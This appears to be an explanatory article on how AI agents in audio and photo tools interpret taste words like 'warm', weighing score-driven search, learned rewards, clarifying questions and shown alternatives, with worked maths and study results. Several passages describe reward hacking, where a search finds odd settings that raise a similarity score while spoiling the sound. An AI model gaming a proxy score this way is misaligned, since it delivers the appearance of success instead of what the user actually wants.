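# How creative-tool agents act on taste words: trusting a similarity score, asking the user, or showing alternatives

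## From a taste word to a setting, and the choice the agent faces

A taste word is a subjective description of a wanted result, such as "warm" or "crisp" for a sound or "moody" for a photo. Musicians have long used such words with recording engineers, and can now use them with software agents, which are programs that take a request in ordinary language and operate a creative tool to carry it out. Suppose a singer types "make this vocal warmer". An ordinary equalizer has parameters, which are numeric settings such as the gain of one frequency band, but none of them is labeled "warmth". The agent has to find parameter values that the singer will accept as warmer.

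### One request, followed through

An equalizer makes chosen ranges of frequency louder or quieter. In *Social-EQ*, Cartwright and Pardo (2013) give a sample instruction for making a violin "warmer", which is to boost two bands, 200–500 hertz and 2–4 kilohertz, by 4 decibels. An agent could do something similar to the vocal. It could also build an effect chain, a series of audio effects applied in order, such as an equalizer followed by a little reverb (the simulated echo of a room). In *Weighting-Function–Based Rapid Mapping of Descriptors to Audio Processing Parameters*, Sabin, Rafii and Pardo (2011) point out that ten parameters with ten values each allow ten billion combinations, so nobody can listen to them all.

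The number of parameters is only part of the difficulty. Pardo, Cartwright and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Build Natural Audio Production Interfaces*, distinguish three "spaces" that users of audio software have to move between: the parameters, the sound as a listener perceives it, and the words people use to describe that perception. Musicians usually know what they want as a sound or a description, but the software accepts only parameters. Changes in a parameter are often far from proportional to the changes a listener hears, and the effect of one setting may depend on several others.

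Once the agent has picked its values, the tool renders a new version of the vocal. The singer listens and decides whether it is warmer and whether it is better. That judgment is what matters, but getting it takes the singer's time, so an agent that compares hundreds of settings cannot ask for one on each. It may compute a number instead.

The usual candidate is a similarity score. A neural network turns the phrase "a warm vocal" into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and does the same with the rendered audio. Training has arranged these lists so that related items lie close together. CLAP is a family of networks that places text and audio in one shared space, and CLIP is the older counterpart for text and images. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

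cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The phrase "a warm vocal" has the embedding (3, 4), with length 5, and the unprocessed recording has the embedding (1, 0), with length 1. The recording's score is (3×1 + 4×0) / (5×1) = 0.60. A gentle boost to the low frequencies changes its embedding to (12, 5), with length 13, and raises the score to 56/65, or about 0.86. A heavier boost changes the embedding to (4, 3), with a score of 24/25 = 0.96, so an agent that trusts the score prefers the heavier boost. Doubling that last embedding to (8, 6)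 would not change the score, which depends only on the embeddings' directions.

Another way to get a number is to use a reward model, which is trained on human ratings or choices to predict which result people will prefer. Unlike the similarity score, which measures how well a sound fits a phrase, a reward model could in principle learn that listeners prefer the gentle boost even though the heavier one fits the phrase more closely. Both numbers are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of what is wanted, which here is the singer's satisfaction.

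For this request, the similarity score can be a poor guide to whether the user will be satisfied. Sabin, Rafii and Pardo had listeners hear a female singer through many different equalizer curves and rate how "warm" each version was. For one listener, warmth meant a large boost to the low frequencies and a modest cut in the middle. For another, it meant mainly a cut to the low frequencies, with a modest boost in the middle and at the top. Both rated consistently, so carelessness does not explain the difference. Sabin and colleagues chose the pair from nineteen listeners as an illustration, so the example shows that such a clash can happen, not that it is common. A score computed only from the word and the audio would rank the candidate vocals identically for these two people, and at least one of them would get the wrong one. Improving the network would not fix this, because the agent needs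 some information about the person to serve both.

### How software came to handle taste words

The idea that computers should help people who recognize what they want but cannot specify it predates these networks. *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) addressed this problem in computer graphics, where an artist may have to choose the position, type and direction of every light in a scene. In one existing method, inverse design, the user supplied a formula and the computer searched for the settings that maximized it. This method fails when the user can recognize a good image but cannot define one in advance.

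Marks and colleagues had the computer prepare a gallery, a set of candidate results shown together. For one scene, the program generated 5,000 random lights and kept 584 that produced clearly different images, which the user could browse in rows of eight. The program also needed a measure of how much two images differ, but used it only to keep near-duplicates out of the gallery. The user still chose the best image. Marks and colleagues argued that similarity between images can often be measured even where quality cannot, which bears directly on what to expect from a similarity score today.

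In audio, the method of Sabin and colleagues derives the setting from the user's own ratings. The user picks a recording and a word. The program plays the recording through a series of equalizer curves with random peaks and dips, and after each one the user moves a slider between "very opposite" and "very" to show how well the sound fits the word. For each of 40 frequency bands, the program then fits a straight line relating the gain in that band to the ratings. The slopes of these lines make up a new equalizer curve, which boosts a band if the ratings for "warm" tend to rise as the band gets louder and cuts it if they tend to fall. The user receives a single "warm" slider that applies the curve more or less strongly or inverts it. This defines warmth for one person and one recording, and the user must give a couple of dozen ratings before making any useful edit.

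Crowdsourcing spread the work of rating over many people. Cartwright and Pardo put the rating task on the web as SocialEQ and let participants choose which word to teach. After discarding careless sessions, they had 324 different words from 731 sessions. "Warm" was the most popular, with 57 sessions, though it was also the example in the instructions. Zheng, Seetharaman and Pardo, in *SocialFX*, studied a crowdsourced vocabulary that also covered compression, an effect that evens out loud and quiet passages. A program can average many people's curves for a word and offer the result to a new user who has rated nothing.

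Seetharaman and Pardo's *Audealize* is a full interface built on such data, with 394 words for equalization and 369 for reverb. It places the words on a two-dimensional map, with words of similar effect near each other, and clicking "warm" or "underwater" applies the matching setting. Collecting the words from the public was worthwhile because only 27 of the 394 equalizer words, about 7 percent, appeared in the preset lists of the two commercial programs they checked, Adobe Audition and Ableton Live. In a study with 432 sessions by non-experts, participants who were asked to make a recording fit a word rated the map above conventional controls on every question, for both effects. Seetharaman and Pardo also imagined a similar Photoshop tool that would make pictures "warmer".

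A map of this kind covers only the words that people have taught it. When a user typed an unknown word into the search box, Audealize looked for synonyms on the map. If it found none, it invited the user to teach it the word by rating examples, eight for the equalizer and eighteen for reverb. It could not handle longer descriptions.

CLIP and CLAP removed the fixed vocabulary. Both learn from large collections of text paired with images (CLIP) or recordings (CLAP), pulling the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushing mismatched ones apart. The trained network can then embed any phrase a user types. *SynthScribe* (Brade, Newsome and colleagues, 2023) used a version of CLAP to search 3,529 preset synthesizer sounds by free description, without anyone labeling them first. A singer had asked one musician interviewed for the study to make a synthesizer part "more dreamy", the kind of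 request that a closed list tends to miss. *Text2FX* (Chu, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) used CLAP embeddings to change sounds by adjusting the parameters of audio effects.

CLAP's open vocabulary covers far more requests than the equalizer map, but the evidence for each one is less direct. The map's entry for "warm" comes from people who listened to equalized sound and rated it against that word. CLAP's placement of "warm" comes from texts that accompany recordings, and the people involved may never have judged an equalizer setting.

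### What is in use in late 2026

Agents of this kind are now ordinary commercial software. In June, Adobe (2026) announced that it was rolling out its creative agent across Premiere, Photoshop, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io, where it carries out multi-step work from a description of the outcome. By its November 10 Creative Cloud announcement, Adobe (2026) had added After Effects. In Premiere, a video editor, the agent can now adjust color and exposure across an entire sequence at once. A request to make a film scene "moodier" raises the same problem as the warmer vocal, but the agent's choice affects many clips.

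Adobe also previewed local connections that will let other companies' agents work inside Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects on the user's own computer. The connections use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. The agent changes the native project files, and layers and sequences stay editable, so the user can correct the work by hand. A private beta is planned for early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026).

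Two other features are more relevant to vague requests. Generative Restyle, new in Photoshop, turns a typed edit into adjustable sliders, which Adobe says control lighting and color, among other things. These sliders resemble the personal "warm" knob of 2011, except that the user doesn't have to rate examples first. Adobe (2026) has also introduced a Plan Mode in Firefly, its AI studio, where the user can review, edit and approve the agent's plan before work starts or let the agent run on its own. Users can also set preferences such as colors and brand guidelines once and apply them to every project. However, approving a plan only checks the steps, so a singer who approves "boost the low frequencies" may still dislike the result.

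Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (April 2026) introduced connectors that let the company's AI model, Claude, work with creative software. The Adobe connector drew on more than 50 Creative Cloud tools, and the one for the 3D program Blender let Claude write scripts that changed objects throughout a scene. The audio connectors in that release did less. The Ableton connector based Claude's answers on the official documentation, and the Splice connector searched a catalog of samples. A singer who asked for a warmer vocal through the Ableton connector could get instructions for using the equalizer, but the connector, as Anthropic described it, would not change the settings itself.

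Neither company mentions a similarity score or reward model that decides when an edit is warm or moody enough in describing these features and connectors. They may use one, or they may rely on a language model's general judgment. Because outsiders can't tell which, most of what we can say about trusting scores has to come from research systems whose workings are public.

### Act, ask or show

An agent asked to "make this vocal warmer" has three basic options. It can search for the setting with the highest similarity score and return that one result. It can ask a question before producing anything, such as whether the singer wants more body in the low notes or less edge in the high ones. Or it can render several versions that are warm in different ways and let the singer choose.

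Supporters of the three approaches disagree first about how far a similarity score can replace a listener's judgment. If the highest-scoring vocal is nearly always the one people hear as warmest, acting on the score is fast, and asking the user or showing alternatives wastes time. But a score that is reliable for ordinary edits may fail when an agent searches hard for the highest score, because the search finds odd settings that raise the score and spoil the sound, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Anyone who expects this will want a person to listen before the agent commits to a setting, however well the score does on average.

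They also differ in how much they assume people vary. If nearly every singer means by "warm" what the first of the two listeners meant, the agent can take that meaning for granted. If the second listener is just as typical, the agent needs to find out which kind of person it is working for, either by asking or by showing alternatives. A question is easy to produce and can rule out half the possibilities at once, but it helps only if the singer can answer in words. Showing alternatives relies on recognition, the ability that Marks and colleagues built on in 1997, but it takes rendering time and attentive listening, which is slower than looking because sounds have to be heard one after another.

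This choice matters more when mistakes are harder to fix. A single undo reverses a wrong equalizer setting on one vocal, and the singer's complaint ("no, less muddy") gives the agent useful information, so a poor first guess can be a good way to start. If the agent applies a wrong idea of "moody" to every clip of a film, the mistake takes much more work to find and fix.

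## Acting on the score: how it works and the case for it

An agent that returns a single result without consulting the user has to translate the user's words into parameter settings. Researchers have built systems that do this in four ways: searching for the settings with the best similarity score, having a language model write the settings directly, retrieving an existing preset, and training an agent in advance with rewards for good edits. A search computes the score for every candidate setting, a trained agent needs it only during training, and a language model that writes the settings directly may not need one at all.

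### Searching for the best score

Text2FX, the system by Chu and colleagues, starts with random effect settings, renders the recording through them and computes the CLAP embedding of the result. It then calculates how a slight change to each parameter would alter the loss (the quantity that the search minimizes), shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and renders again. This procedure, gradient descent, is also used to train neural networks, but here only the effect settings change and the network stays fixed. The equalizer has six bands and 18 parameters, and the reverb has 23 parameters. Each search runs for 600 steps, although in preliminary runs the loss settled after 300 to 400. A random start can lead to a poor result, so the program runs the search three times and keeps the run with the lowest loss.

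Chu and colleagues tried two losses. The cosine loss is one minus the similarity score, so lowering it pulls the audio's embedding toward the embedding of the word. They expected trouble with recordings that are already warm, where the search might change nothing or might raise the score by altering something else, such as the volume. The directional loss compares changes instead of positions. It needs a second phrase for the opposite of the request, and it favors edits that move the audio the same way as the step from "not warm" to "warm":

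directional loss = 1 − cos(A₂ − A₁, T₂ − T₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the embeddings of the recording before and after the edit, and T₁ and T₂ are those of "not warm" and "warm".

The choice of loss can change which edit wins. In the earlier two-number example, "a warm vocal" had the embedding (3, 4), the recording (1, 0), the gentle boost (12, 5) and the heavy boost (4, 3), and the heavy boost won on similarity by 0.96 to 0.86. Suppose that "a vocal that is not warm" has the embedding (−1, 2). The step from that phrase to "a warm vocal" is then (4, 2). The gentle boost moves the recording by (11, 5), which has a cosine of almost 1.00 with that step. The heavy boost moves it by (3, 3), with a cosine of 0.95, so the gentle boost wins under the directional loss. The network and the word are the same in both cases, so whoever picks the loss has already made a decision about taste. The directional loss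 also assumes that a user who asks for warmth thinks the recording lacks it. That fits "make it warm" better than "make it warmer", since a singer who asks for "warmer" may already find the vocal warm and want more.

To test the results with listeners, Chu and colleagues wrote 60 prompts, 20 each for the equalizer, the reverb and the two in sequence. Half were single words, such as "muffled" or "ethereal", and half were longer phrases, such as "like a hazy surreal dream". Listeners heard the original recording and four versions of it: one for each loss, one with random settings and one unprocessed. They rated each version from −2, for a change in a wrong or unrelated direction, to +2, for a definite change in the right one. Chu and colleagues removed people who failed a hearing check and evaluations that gave the unprocessed copy a clearly nonzero rating, which left 924 evaluations from 167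 people. The table gives the share of evaluations with a positive rating.

| Effects | Cosine loss | Directional loss | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | 48% | 45% | 22% |
| Reverb | 52% | 53% | 49% |
| Equalizer, then reverb | 47% | 51% | 30% |

One automatic attempt therefore went in the right direction about half the time. For the equalizer, this was twice the rate of random settings, so CLAP evidently captures something useful about words like "bright" and "mellow". For reverb, the search barely beat random settings. This may be because the prompts used words like "spacious", "echoey" and "cavernous", and almost any added reverb makes a recording sound more that way, which leaves a search little to improve on.

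The failures are also milder than a 50 percent rate suggests, because a rating of zero, meaning no noticeable change, counts as a failure. The directional loss tended to produce subtle or moderate changes, and its average rating was positive in 10 of 12 prompt categories. The cosine loss produced some very good results and some very bad ones, and its average was positive in only 5. Since the two often failed on different requests, listeners who could choose the better output would have been satisfied more often, which supports showing alternatives. However, the participants were judging somebody else's request, and only the direction of the change, so a vocal they rated as definitely warmer might still be one the singer would reject.

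Gradient descent works only with effects whose output the program can differentiate, meaning that it can calculate how the sound responds to a tiny change in each setting. Many commercial effects don't allow this. Ki, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FxSearcher*, avoided the problem with Bayesian optimization. Their program fits a statistical model to the settings it has scored so far. For any untried setting, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The program picks a setting that looks promising or that lies in a poorly explored region, renders it, scores it and updates the model, for at most 100 rounds. It controls six effects, including distortion and pitch shifting, through 26 parameters, four of which are on/off switches. The score has a second term that penalizes similarity to a fixed description of bad sound ("harsh, distorted, muddy, unclear, oversaturated,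 unpleasant"):

score = cos(audio, request) − cos(audio, bad-sound description)

Sixteen participants rated how well each result fitted its prompt, from 1 to 5. FxSearcher averaged 3.48 on speech, compared with 2.28 for Text2FX. The gap was smaller on instruments, 3.46 to 3.19. Without the penalty, FxSearcher's overall average fell from 3.47 to 2.99 even though similarity to the request rose slightly, an early hint of the reward hacking problem. However, some musicians want a harsh or distorted guitar, and the penalty then works against their request.

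It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the search method, because FxSearcher had six effects to work with and Text2FX had two. A pitch shifter can change a voice in ways that no equalizer can, and in Ki and colleagues' tests on speech, adding the pitch shifter raised the similarity score more than adding any other effect. GPT-5 also wrote 120 of the 150 prompts, so the test provides little evidence about the words that musicians use.

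### Letting a language model write the settings

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about mixing, so they may already be able to link a word like "warm" to a boost in the low mids. Doh, Koo and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Can Large Language Models Predict Audio Effects Parameters from Natural Language?*, using a system called LLM2Fx. They prompted general-purpose models to answer as an expert audio engineer and return numerical parameters for an equalizer or reverb. The models had no special training and never received the audio, though some prompts included measurements of the recording, the effect's code, or five worked examples. *Population-Aligned Audio Reproduction With LLM-Based Equalizers* (2026) also starts from the user's description, unlike older automatic equalizers, which analyze the signal and aim for an objectively "correct" sound.

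Doh and colleagues used no listeners. They took the crowdsourced settings for each word from the SocialFX data, processed recordings with them, and measured how far the model's results lay from the crowd's. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares two whole collections of sounds:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are sounds made with the model's settings, y and y′ are sounds made with the crowd's, and E stands for an average. The function k is close to 1 for similar sounds and close to 0 for different ones. If the two collections are alike, the last term cancels the first two and the distance is zero.

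For the equalizer, GPT-4o had a distance of 0.22, against 0.53 for random settings. Two halves of the crowd's own settings differed by 0.09, which is about as close as any method could get. Reverb was harder, and GPT-4o's distance of 0.70 was barely better than the 0.75 for random settings. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached 0.45, and 0.28 with worked examples. Part of the gain from worked examples may come from hints about the answers, because the sample reverb prompt in the appendix has examples for "warm", "echo" and "distorted", which are also test words. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what the approach can do now.

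Text2FX's distance on the equalizer part of this test was 0.55, no better than random, although listeners in its own study had approved of its equalizer edits twice as often as random ones. Both findings can be right, because MMD measures how well a method reproduces the full spread of settings the crowd chose for a word. A method that always returns the same acceptable setting therefore scores poorly. The ranking also reversed when Ki and colleagues had people listen. LLM2Fx came last, with 1.77 on speech and 2.70 on instruments, which they attributed to its ignoring the source audio. This evidence doesn't show whether a language model or a search makes the better first guess at "warm".

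Doh and colleagues also tested only seven words, narrowed from an initial 765 equalizer words. They merged synonyms, dropped rare words and then removed every word that simple classifiers could not recognize from the processed audio better than chance. That last step removed "happy" and "cool". "Moody" has more in common with those two than with "bright" or "loud", so the test left out much of what makes taste words difficult.

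The follow-up system also receives the audio. Doh, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM2Fx-Tools*, connected an audio encoder to a language model with four billion parameters and trained it to write a plan before acting. It analyzes the request, selects from nine effects and decides their order before setting the values. Without the written plan, accuracy in identifying the right effects dropped from 80 to 67 percent. In a listening test, 16 people rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely each system had reproduced the effects in a reference recording. LLM2Fx-Tools scored 62.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.5, and the untouched recording 39.1. Two simpler systems scored 34.9 and 16.2, so their edits were worse than leaving the recording alone, a risk for every agent that acts on a guess. The system had one important advantage in this task, a recording of the desired result to copy, which a singer who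 asks for "warmer" usually doesn't have.

*RIME* (Schaffer and Singh, 2026) comes closer to a real session. Its agent isolates one instrument from a finished mix, processes it, mixes it back in, and checks the audio again before the next step. To train and test such agents, Schaffer and Singh generated about 15,000 examples. For each one, they sampled a plausible edit, then had a language model describe it at three levels: with exact settings, with effect names but no numbers, and by overall character alone, as in "apply a delicate shimmer".

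Schaffer and Singh also give what is probably the best theoretical reason for acting without asking. They argue that studio language, built up over decades, is "surprisingly consistent", so an experienced engineer can turn "warmer" into a specific recipe. If so, an agent can learn the recipes. Existing models still struggled with the task, though training on the synthetic data helped. But the test can't show whether musicians use this language consistently, because each vague instruction describes one particular edit, and a different edit counts as an error even if a musician would like it just as much.

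### Retrieving a preset

A preset is a complete group of settings saved for reuse. Choosing one avoids the strange combinations of settings that a search can produce, and the user can still adjust it afterward. *TimberAgent* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach for electric guitar with 1,063 presets and 204 queries.

The main contribution of He and colleagues is a different way to measure similarity between sounds. An ordinary embedding averages a recording into a single list of numbers, which can lose the pulsing of a tremolo or the grain of a distortion. They instead pass the audio through a speech network, reduce the network's internal activity to 32 features, and record in a 32 × 32 table how strongly each pair of features is active at the same time. The program then picks the preset whose table has the highest cosine similarity with the query's. Two fast tremolos match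 even if their pulses don't line up, because the table doesn't record when the features were active.

The average error in the retrieved settings was 8.0, compared with 22.3 for CLAP audio embeddings and 24.2 for a search over text labels. Most of this gain came from a minority of hard queries, and the median improvement over CLAP was only 0.07.

These queries were mainly audio, and taste words alone did much worse. In a separate stress test on an older set of 211 queries, He and colleagues replaced every accurate description with the phrase "warm guitar tone". The text search's error rose from 1.5 to 12.7, while the error of a search by audio example stayed at 0.3. Some recordings in the older set could appear both as queries and as answers, so only the contrast is informative. An agent given only the word "warm" is in the same position as that text search.

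He and colleagues also ran a listening study with 26 people. The retrieved presets averaged 71.6 out of 100 and manually tuned settings averaged 51.7. The logs do not record who did the tuning or how long they spent on it, so the result does not establish that the retrieved presets are better than a competent engineer's settings. When participants rated similarity to a reference sound, the retrieved presets averaged 42.3 and a hidden copy of the reference averaged 89.0.

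### Training an agent with rewards

Photo researchers have gone furthest in building the score into the agent itself. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *JarvisArt*, trained a model to operate more than 200 tools in Adobe Lightroom, a photo editor. It first learned from 50,000 examples with written reasoning. Then came reinforcement learning on 5,000 more: the model produced four attempts at each request, a program scored them, and the training made the above-average attempts more likely. The score is a sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1:

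R = R(format) + R(operations) + R(perceptual quality)

The format reward checks that the output has the right structure. The operations reward compares the agent's edit with a reference edit, averaging the overlap in chosen tools, the overlap in the names of adjusted parameters, and the closeness of the values. For an ordinary slider, closeness is one minus the difference divided by the slider's range. If the reference raises exposure by 1.0 and the agent raises it by 0.5, on a slider from −5 to +5, the closeness is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. Since different settings can produce nearly the same picture, the third reward compares the pictures, with a weight of 0.4 on color distribution and 0.6 on pixel differences.

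Despite its name, the perceptual quality reward measures only resemblance to one reference photo, not quality. Human taste entered earlier, when people chose the most pleasing of several candidate edits that a model had proposed. The model was then prompted again to write an instruction that fit the chosen edit.

Both comparison rewards raised JarvisArt's score. On a scale from 0 to 10, with Gemini 2 Flash as the judge, the full system scored 8.52, compared with 8.04 without the perceptual reward and 8.15 without the operations reward. GPT-4o scored 9.18, but it redraws the whole picture, and its average pixel difference from the reference was 22.8, compared with 12.4 for JarvisArt.

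Lin and colleagues also ran a study in which 80 participants rated JarvisArt above three other systems for visual appeal and for preserving the content of the photo. Another 30 people used both JarvisArt and Lightroom, and 93 percent rated their willingness to use JarvisArt in future at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 43 percent for Lightroom. This is good evidence that people would rather type a request than adjust a panel of sliders. It doesn't show that the photos came out as they had imagined, and this second study compared JarvisArt with manual editing, not with an agent that asks questions or shows options.

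Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RETOUCHIQ* against rewarding an edit for resembling a single reference edit, because a request for "autumn vibes" has many good answers and such a reward penalizes all but one. They instead use a reward model that takes the original photo, the instruction and the edited photo, writes criteria for that case, and then gives a score.

Wu and colleagues trained this reward model on pairs of edits to the same photo, one made by a real user and the other a worse copy with some settings missing or wrong. But the reward model has to score the agent's edits, whose faults are more complicated than a single bad exposure value. They therefore trained it again with the agent's own attempts as the worse examples, and alternated between improving the agent and improving the reward model.

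On 300 requests based on real editing histories, the agent trained with this reward model had higher overall scores than one trained with a resemblance reward: 7.51 to 6.87 for improving quality, 7.31 to 7.04 for changing style, and 6.65 to 6.51 for local retouching. The gains are consistent but small outside the first category. The judge, GLM-4.5V, had also annotated the training data and produced the deliberately worse edits, so the agent may have learned that model's preferences. Wu and colleagues report no ratings by people. A model also inferred the instructions from the photos before and after editing, without anyone asking the users what they wanted. The second round of training assumes that the user's edit is always better than the agent's, so an original and good answer to "autumn vibes" counts as the worse one. This brings back part of the problem that the reward model was meant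 to solve.

### The case for a quick first attempt

The case for acting on the score holds even if the agent's first guess is right only half the time, because the user can reverse a wrong setting on one vocal with a single undo.

Most of these systems return settings and leave the source untouched, so a partly wrong answer is still useful. If the vocal is warmer but has become boomy, the singer can lower one band by 2 decibels and keep the rest. Chu and colleagues consider this kind of adjustment essential because people disagree about "warm", and they describe the output of Text2FX as "ballpark" settings for the user to refine. This helps people most when they know which band to lower. Beginners, the tool's main intended users, would often need a simpler control.

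Speed favors acting on the score only if the agent can produce a result about as quickly as the user could answer a question. With stored embeddings, the retrieval step in TimberAgent takes about 5 milliseconds. But when Ki and colleagues timed three systems on a single graphics card, FxSearcher and LLM2Fx took about 72 seconds per sample, and Text2FX took 197 seconds for speech. A user could answer several questions in three minutes, though faster hardware and models will have reduced these times.

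Another argument is that users learn more from a concrete result than from a question. A singer who could not have answered the question in advance may still be able to say what is wrong with a version they have heard. Schaffer and Singh describe studio work as this kind of loop, in which the producer makes a fix, everyone listens, and somebody asks for another change. The comparison is persuasive, but none of these studies tested it by giving one group of users a first attempt and asking another group a question.

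This makes the user's second request very important, but it is easy to mishandle. If the singer says "now make it heavier", a language model that is simply given the new request may rewrite every setting, including the ones the singer liked. *InstructFX2FX* (Yu, Liessens Dujardin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps the existing effects and their values from turn to turn. A language model chooses any new effects and their starting values, and a CLAP search then adjusts the settings from their current values. The system saves snapshots during the search and offers them on a slider, so the user can stop at "slightly heavier" without knowing what changed. This would suit the beginner who cannot read an equalizer.

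Yu and colleagues tested ten pairs of successive instructions, such as "warm" and then "bright", on violin and piano recordings. As a reference for each pair, they stacked the crowdsourced equalizer settings for the two words. Their system came closer to the reference than a language model prompted a second time did for nine of the ten pairs, with the largest gain for "warm" followed by "heavy". In a separate test with single words, the CLAP search improved on the language model's first guess for every word except "warm", or seven out of eight.

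These are distances between audio measurements, and Yu and colleagues ran no listening test. They also report that the search may drift or overshoot if it keeps running, and that each turn takes seconds, which they consider a limitation for production software. So there is reasonable evidence that a second instruction can be applied without undoing the first, but no evidence yet that users get what they want in two turns.

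How well correction works may also depend on how the user phrases it. *Agentic Music Post-Production* (2026) describes MixAgent, a system that plans and makes a mix, then revises it in response to feedback. Numerical corrections brought its mixes closer to the target than advice about how the music sounded or which tool to use. If a singer answers the first attempt with "less muddy", the agent again has to turn a taste word into numbers.

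## Asking first: how it works and the case for it

Sabin and colleagues' first listener wanted more low frequencies in a "warm" vocal, while the second wanted fewer. An agent cannot tell from the request and the recording which of these listeners it is working for, however long it searches. Supporters of asking first conclude that the agent should ask the user, the only person who knows.

### What the request leaves out

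Image generation offers a simple test of this argument. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, compared two systems on 29 professional design tasks, such as logos, posters and interiors. A language model with the full design brief played the user, while the systems received only a short version. One system rewrote it into a detailed request without asking anything, and the other, the researchers' own, asked questions first. The researchers then measured how similar each image was to reference images made from the full brief.

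Average similarity was 0.47 for the short request, 0.51 after automatic rewriting and 0.61 after questions, but the pattern varied by task. For interior design, rewriting raised similarity from 0.36 to 0.62, nearly as high as the 0.67 reached with questions. For paintings, rewriting lowered it slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37, while questions raised it to 0.46. A model can probably guess much of what a furnished room contains, whereas a painting depends more on one person's idea of it. Each category had only a few tasks, so this is weak evidence at best, but the meaning of "moody" also seems to depend on the person.

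People who take commissions already work by asking questions. In interviews for *Brief2Design* (2026), a professional designer said of requests with few details that "by asking questions, we can uncover the request's content". *MAIA* (2026) describes an "articulation bottleneck" in art commissions, where clients have a feeling about the picture they want but lack the terms an artist could act on. Its system questions the client step by step and must get the client's approval before adding any visual element of its own to the brief. An audio agent under the same rule could suggest a little distortion to warm the vocal, but would need the user's approval before adding it.

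However, an agent should not ask about every detail the user leaves out. A singer who asks for a warmer vocal also has not specified the reverb length or the width of each equalizer band, and would soon tire of an agent that asked about everything.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory has a standard way to choose, the value of information. This is how much better the expected result becomes once the agent has an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as follows:

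V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a possible question, o is the user's answer, y is a result the agent could produce, U(y) is the user's satisfaction with that result, and E is a probability-weighted average. The last term is the highest expected satisfaction the agent can achieve by acting now. For the first term, the agent finds the best result for each answer the user might give, then averages the expected satisfaction with those results according to how likely each answer is. The difference between the two terms is the expected gain in satisfaction from asking the question.

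Suppose the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that the singer wants more body in the low notes and a 40 percent chance that they want less harshness at the top. The singer would give the right edit 10 points and the wrong one 2. Without asking, the agent's best choice is to add body, which has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. If the singer can say which edit they want, asking raises the expected score to 10, a gain of 3.2 points. If the agent's estimate for body were 95 percent instead, the expected score without asking would be 9.6, and asking would add only 0.4.

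The value of asking also depends on how well the singer can answer. If their answers are right 80 percent of the time, the expected result is 8.4 points and the question is worth 1.6. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, the question is worth nothing. Even if such a singer says "less harshness", the agent scores the two edits equally, so it has no reason to change its plan. This is a real danger with taste words, since people may type "warmer" because they have no more exact way to say what they want.

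Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a questioning procedure on this idea, which they credit to Howard (1966). Their example was prenatal testing, where the best choice depends on how a patient weighs the risk of a miscarriage against the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians had often applied a single set of values to everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. The procedure instead starts with a probability distribution over what patients want, which it can estimate from similar people. It then repeatedly asks the question with the highest value and updates the distribution, until the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold.

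An audio agent could start in the same way from the crowdsourced equalizer curves for "warm", then ask only enough to learn which contributors' taste this singer shares. Chajewska and colleagues also warn that people find questions about their preferences hard. Their questions required patients to compare a health outcome with a gamble, and a significant share of people gave inconsistent answers even after training. A question about low notes is much easier, but it can still be hard for someone who has never used an equalizer.

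Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, added a penalty for each question and a probability that the answer is wrong. A question is then worth asking if its value exceeds the penalty. He also pointed out that an agent that judges questions one at a time can miss questions that are only useful together. Suppose a heavy, tape-like treatment would suit the singer only if they want an old-fashioned sound and don't mind losing some clarity. Learning just one of these things may not justify the treatment, so each question seems worthless by itself and the agent asks neither, although two yeses would change the edit. Boutilier therefore planned the whole sequence of questions.

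His model assumes that the user's preferences never change during the conversation. That is reasonable for a short interview about a settled preference, but less reasonable when the user is still working out what "moody" should mean for a particular film.

### Asking about what is uncertain and important

No agent can calculate the formula exactly for an open-ended request, because it would have to consider every possible question, answer and result. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a simpler rule for image generation in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024). A language model turns the request into a "belief graph", which lists the things that may appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. Each uncertain item has a probability and an importance score between 0 and 1. In their example of a homemade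 breakfast on a wooden table, the agent gives a 35 percent chance that the picture should include a fork, which the user never mentioned, and a 9 percent chance that the cuisine is American.

Their first agent asks about the item with the highest product of importance and entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

score = importance × entropy, where entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more options. For a "moody" photo, suppose the user is equally likely to want a darker picture or colder colors. The entropy is 1, and multiplying it by an importance of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9. Film grain might have four equally likely amounts and so an entropy of 2, but with an importance of only 0.2, its score is 0.4. The agent therefore asks whether the user wants a darker picture or colder colors.

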